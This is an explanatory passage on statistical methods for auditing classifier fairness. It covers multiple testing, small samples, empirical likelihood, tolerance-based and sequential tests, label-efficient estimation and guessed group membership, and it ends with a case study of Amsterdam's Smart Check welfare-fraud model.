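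Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, found this problem in American census survey data. After an adjustment for equalised odds, the worst-hit of about a dozen subgroups typically lost 7.6 points more accuracy than the population as a whole. Two unadjusted models from separate runs of the same procedure differed by 5.6 points on the same measure, so much of that loss may not be harm caused by the adjustment. An auditor can make a similar check by simulating how large the biggest gap would be if every group had the same true rate.

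Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If 20 groups all match a known benchmark, and the auditor tests each one separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. The procedure ranks the groups from smallest to largest p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no true gap. With five groups and a 5% limit, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.01, the next with 0.02, and so on up to 0.05. It then finds the last p-value within its limit and flags that group and all those before it. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.018, 0.035, 0.045 and 0.30, it flags two groups, while separate tests would flag four. The paper's guarantee covers groups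 that don't overlap, so it would not cover an audit that tested both women and Black women.

Small samples can hide real gaps too. In the sample of 2,000, suppose the true TPR is 80% for the majority and 65% for the minority. A test at the 5% level would miss this 15-point gap nearly three times in four. Yet the procedure of Tang and colleagues issues a "certificate of fairness" whenever its test finds no significant gap, so a company could improve its chances of getting one by collecting less data. To show that two rates are nearly equal, an auditor has to choose a tolerance and show that the whole confidence interval lies within it. An interval of ±18 points is too wide to fit within a tolerance of 5 points.

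Combining attributes makes all these problems worse. If half of the minority in the example are women, the TPR for minority women is estimated from about ten people. Audits often exclude very small groups, which is reasonable, but an excluded group may have the largest gap. Tomar's minimum of 25 people applies to the size of the whole group, so the TPR of a group that meets it could still depend on two or three actual positives.

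### Intervals from reweighting the sample

Empirical likelihood, the method behind the certificate, produces intervals without a standard error formula. It weights the people in the sample so that the weighted estimate equals a proposed value, while keeping the weights as equal as possible. Suppose a system flagged 16 of 20 positives, and the proposed TPR is 70%. The method gives less weight to the 16 and more to the other four until the weighted TPR is 70%. A statistic measures how unequal the weights are, and the interval contains every value that keeps this statistic below a limit (3.84 for a single rate at the 95% level). At 70% the statistic is 1.03, so 70% is in the interval. The interval runs from 59% to 93%, compared with 62% to 98% from the usual formula.

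The method assumes independent cases, enough people in every group, and some variation within each group. It therefore can't help when the system has flagged all 20 of a group's positives, because the TPR is 100% whatever the weights.

In simulations with 2,000 people in five groups, the 95% regions that Tang and colleagues calculated contained the true gaps 94.8% of the time. Regions from the bootstrap, which recalculates the gaps on many random resamples of the data, contained them 92.9% of the time. A faster version of empirical likelihood cut the computing time for a set of simulations with ten groups from 23 minutes to about one second, but its coverage there was 91.3%, below the bootstrap's 93.3%. These simulations used a continuous measure of error and at least 200 people per group on average, so they provide little evidence about how the methods perform when a TPR is calculated from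 20 people.

### Testing against a tolerated gap

A very large sample can make a trivial gap statistically significant. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) therefore tests whether a gap exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance. The auditor must also decide beforehand which group the gap would harm.

A strict test is for formally declaring a violation, and two more sensitive tests are for early warnings. In large samples, the strict test wrongly declares a violation at most about 5% of the time, and less often when the true gap is well inside the tolerance. The sensitive tests miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms. In a simulation with 26 groups of about 38 people, where every group's true gap was exactly at the tolerance, the strict test flagged at least one group in 5% of audits and the most sensitive test did so in 90%. When every group's gap exceeded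 the tolerance by a fifth of a standard deviation, the strict test flagged 12% of the groups and the most sensitive test flagged 46%.

The sensitive tests raise a false alarm about 5% of the time for a group with no gap, however much data the auditor collects. This happens because part of their statistic compares two random halves of the same group, which gives no information about the gap between groups.

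*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* applies the strict test to the COMPAS PPVs and concludes with 90% confidence that the PPV is at least 2.5 points higher for Black defendants. At both 90% and 95% confidence, the test finds a violation if the tolerance is 1 point but not if it is 3. This calculation treats the white PPV as exact, although it is estimated from 854 people and has a larger standard error than the Black PPV. With both errors included, the lower limit falls to 1.3 points at 90% confidence and 0.6 points at 95%, so at 95% the data no longer establish a gap of more than 1 point.

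This test is based on the assumption that the gap is tolerable unless the data show otherwise, so failing to find a violation does not establish compliance. A regulator who wants proof of compliance has to start by assuming that the gap is too large and require data showing that it is tolerable.

### Stopping early

An auditor who examines cases one at a time may be able to stop early if the answer becomes clear. Repeating an ordinary test after every case would make a false alarm more likely, so sequential audits use different stopping rules. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) compares the likelihood of the data under the best explanation with a gap above the tolerance to the likelihood under the best explanation with a gap within it. The audit stops when the logarithm of the ratio of these likelihoods rises to 2.77, indicating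 a violation, or falls to −1.56, indicating compliance. If the cases or the budget of 4,000 queries run out first, the result is inconclusive.

The audits compared men and women in models that predict high incomes, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. When the gap in the share flagged was 17 points, the audit found the violation after about 200 queries on average. Gaps in the true positive rate (TPR) that were closer to the tolerance were much harder to detect. When the true gap was 7.5 points, 80% of audits were inconclusive, after an average of about 2,750 queries. When it was 8.2 points, 70% were inconclusive, after an average of about 2,500. Access to the models' scores often sped up audits of the share flagged, but didn't consistently help with TPR audits.

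The stopping limits come from a classical test for simpler problems, and Pitsiorlas and colleagues don't claim exact control over mistakes. Their TPR audits start with a pool of people known to be actual positives, so the method saves queries to the model but not necessarily labels. If a quarter of people were positives, an auditor would have to label about 11,000 people to find 2,750.

### Choosing which cases to label

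Some people's labels are more useful than others' for estimating a group's TPR. Suppose a group has 10,000 unlabelled people, and the auditor can label 400 of them.

| | People | Actual positives | Labels in a random sample | Labels when chosen by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,600 | 800 | 104 | 100 |
| Not flagged, score just below the threshold | 1,400 | 170 | 56 | 150 |
| Not flagged, low score | 6,000 | 30 | 240 | 150 |

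A random sample gives a 95% interval of about ±12 points for the TPR of 80%. Using more of the labels on people just below the threshold, where most of the missed positives are, narrows the interval to ±9 points. A random sample would need about 720 labels to match that. The auditor must choose people at random within each row and scale the results up.

The auditor doesn't know the middle column in advance, so an active audit labels people in rounds and uses each round to plan the next. Some audits called active solve a different problem. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) choose which cases to submit to a model whose owner may be trying to hide a disparity. They study gaps in the share of people flagged, which can be measured without knowing true outcomes.

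### Using scores in place of labels

If a risk score is calibrated within a group, adding up the scores gives the expected number of actual positives in that group. An auditor can then estimate error rates without labels. Suppose two groups each have 400 people with the following scores.

| | People in each group | Average score | Actual positives, group one | Actual positives, group two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
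| Flagged | 100 | 0.7 | 70 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 0.1 | 30 | 60 |

The scores imply 70 positives among the flagged people and 30 among the others, so the estimated TPR is 70 / 100, or 70%, in both groups. This is correct for group one, where the scores are calibrated, but the true TPR in group two is 50 / 110, or 45%. The estimate misses this 25-point gap because it relies on the scores being calibrated in both groups, which the audit should check.

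A small labelled sample can correct the scores separately for each group, but the accuracy of the estimated gap depends on the form of the correction. Gao and Gronsbell tested a 2020 method by Ji and others that assumes the correction follows a particular type of curve. When the quality of the scores differed between groups, the method's 95% intervals contained the true TPR gap only about 70% of the time with 400 labels and less than 40% with 1,000. More labels narrowed the intervals but left them centred on a value that understated the gap.

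Their own method, Infairness, uses the labelled cases in each group to model how the outcome depends on the score, the flag and other information, such as age or insurance. It then predicts the probability of a positive outcome for every unlabelled person and calculates the rates from these probabilities. Because the model includes the flag, its average predicted probability matches the share of positives in the labelled data, both among flagged people and among unflagged people. All four rates depend only on these two shares and the proportion flagged, so the estimates approach the true rates as labels accumulate, even if the model is wrong in other ways.

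Infairness assumes that the labelled people are a random sample of everyone in the audit. Gao and Gronsbell applied it to a system that detects depression from discharge summaries, with 872 labelled patients and 28,766 unlabelled ones. Compared with using only the labelled patients, Infairness reduced the variance of the estimated gaps in TPR and FPR between white and non-white patients by at least 43.5%, so the same precision would take 43.5% fewer labels. The confidence intervals became only about a quarter narrower, because their width is proportional to the square root of the variance. That would turn ±18 points into about ±14. In simulations with only 100 labels, about 40 of them in the smaller group, the intervals from Infairness and the other methods were less reliable.

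Labels can also be probabilities. If seven of ten doctors think a patient has a disease, an auditor might record 0.7 instead of 1. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) uses such labels, together with each person's group, to estimate the lowest error any classifier could achieve for a given limit on the TPR gap. This estimate provides a benchmark for a system but does not measure the system's own gap. The theory assumes that each label is the true probability given the person's features, but the paper also includes experiments with noisy labels from an ordinary prediction model.

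### Missing or guessed group membership

Many organisations don't record race, and some people decline to state it, so auditors sometimes guess it from names or addresses. Suppose the true TPR is 60% for a minority and 80% for the majority, and a sample contains 100 minority positives and 900 majority positives. If the guess is right for 80% of each group, the auditor will classify 260 people as minority, of whom 180 belong to the majority. The measured TPRs will be 74% and 79%, a gap of less than 6 points instead of the true 20.

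This calculation assumes that wrong guesses are unrelated to the predictions. If the guess relies on neighbourhood, it may mainly identify minority members who live in poor areas. Credit scores may also be lower in those areas, which could make the measured gap larger than the true one.

When some people's group membership is unknown, the auditor can calculate a range for a group's TPR. Suppose a system flagged 60 of the 100 positives known to belong to the minority, and 30 of the 40 positives who did not state their group. The minority's TPR could be anywhere from 55% (60 / 110), if only the 10 unflagged people among those 40 belonged to the minority, to 69% (90 / 130), if only the 30 flagged people did.

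Tomar studied how missing group labels affect an audit's recommendation about which fairness method to use. Hiding some or all of the labels from the methods changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons. But repeating the audit with complete labels and a different random seed, which also changed the sample, changed the recommendation in 53.8%. A changed recommendation is therefore weak evidence that the missing labels mattered. The experiment used the true groups to measure the gaps, so it doesn't show how much missing labels would distort those measurements.

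Tomar recommends publishing each rate with the list of methods compared, the effects on intersecting groups, and a baseline such as the result of a rerun. An audit should also give the numerator and denominator of every rate, the share of people whose group is unknown, and the accuracy of any guesses about their group. Without these figures, readers can't judge whether a small gap reflects similar treatment or poor data.

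### Amsterdam's welfare applications

Even a careful test may not predict what happens in use. Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications to send to investigators. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and left out gender, nationality and age. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the results. The original model's figures by citizenship were as follows:

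| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positives as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| FPR | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| PPV | 60.4% | 66.7% |

The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row, the share of each group wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. This measure needs outcomes only for the people flagged, so it was easier to check than the FPR. But it equals the FPR multiplied by the group's share of actual negatives, so the gap between groups can differ from the gap in the FPR. Here the gap was 4 points on this measure and 18 points on the FPR.

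The first test used applications from 2021 and 2022, and investigators checked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city's caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

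The city then reweighted its training cases. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. It did the reverse among the other applications. The gap by nationality almost disappeared in testing, but the FPR gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

In the summer of 2023 the city used the adjusted model on all incoming applications, and the gaps reversed. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations while barely improving the chance that an investigation would find a problem. In November the city announced it would abandon the project.

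Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. The reversal is harder to explain, but the applicants may have differed from the people in the training data, and it may have been partly due to chance. For example, if the model wrongly flagged 16.4% of 500 men and 20% of 500 women, the difference would be 3.6 points plus or minus 4.8.

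The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. The entry still describes the model as treating groups more equally than the existing process does on almost all sensitive characteristics.
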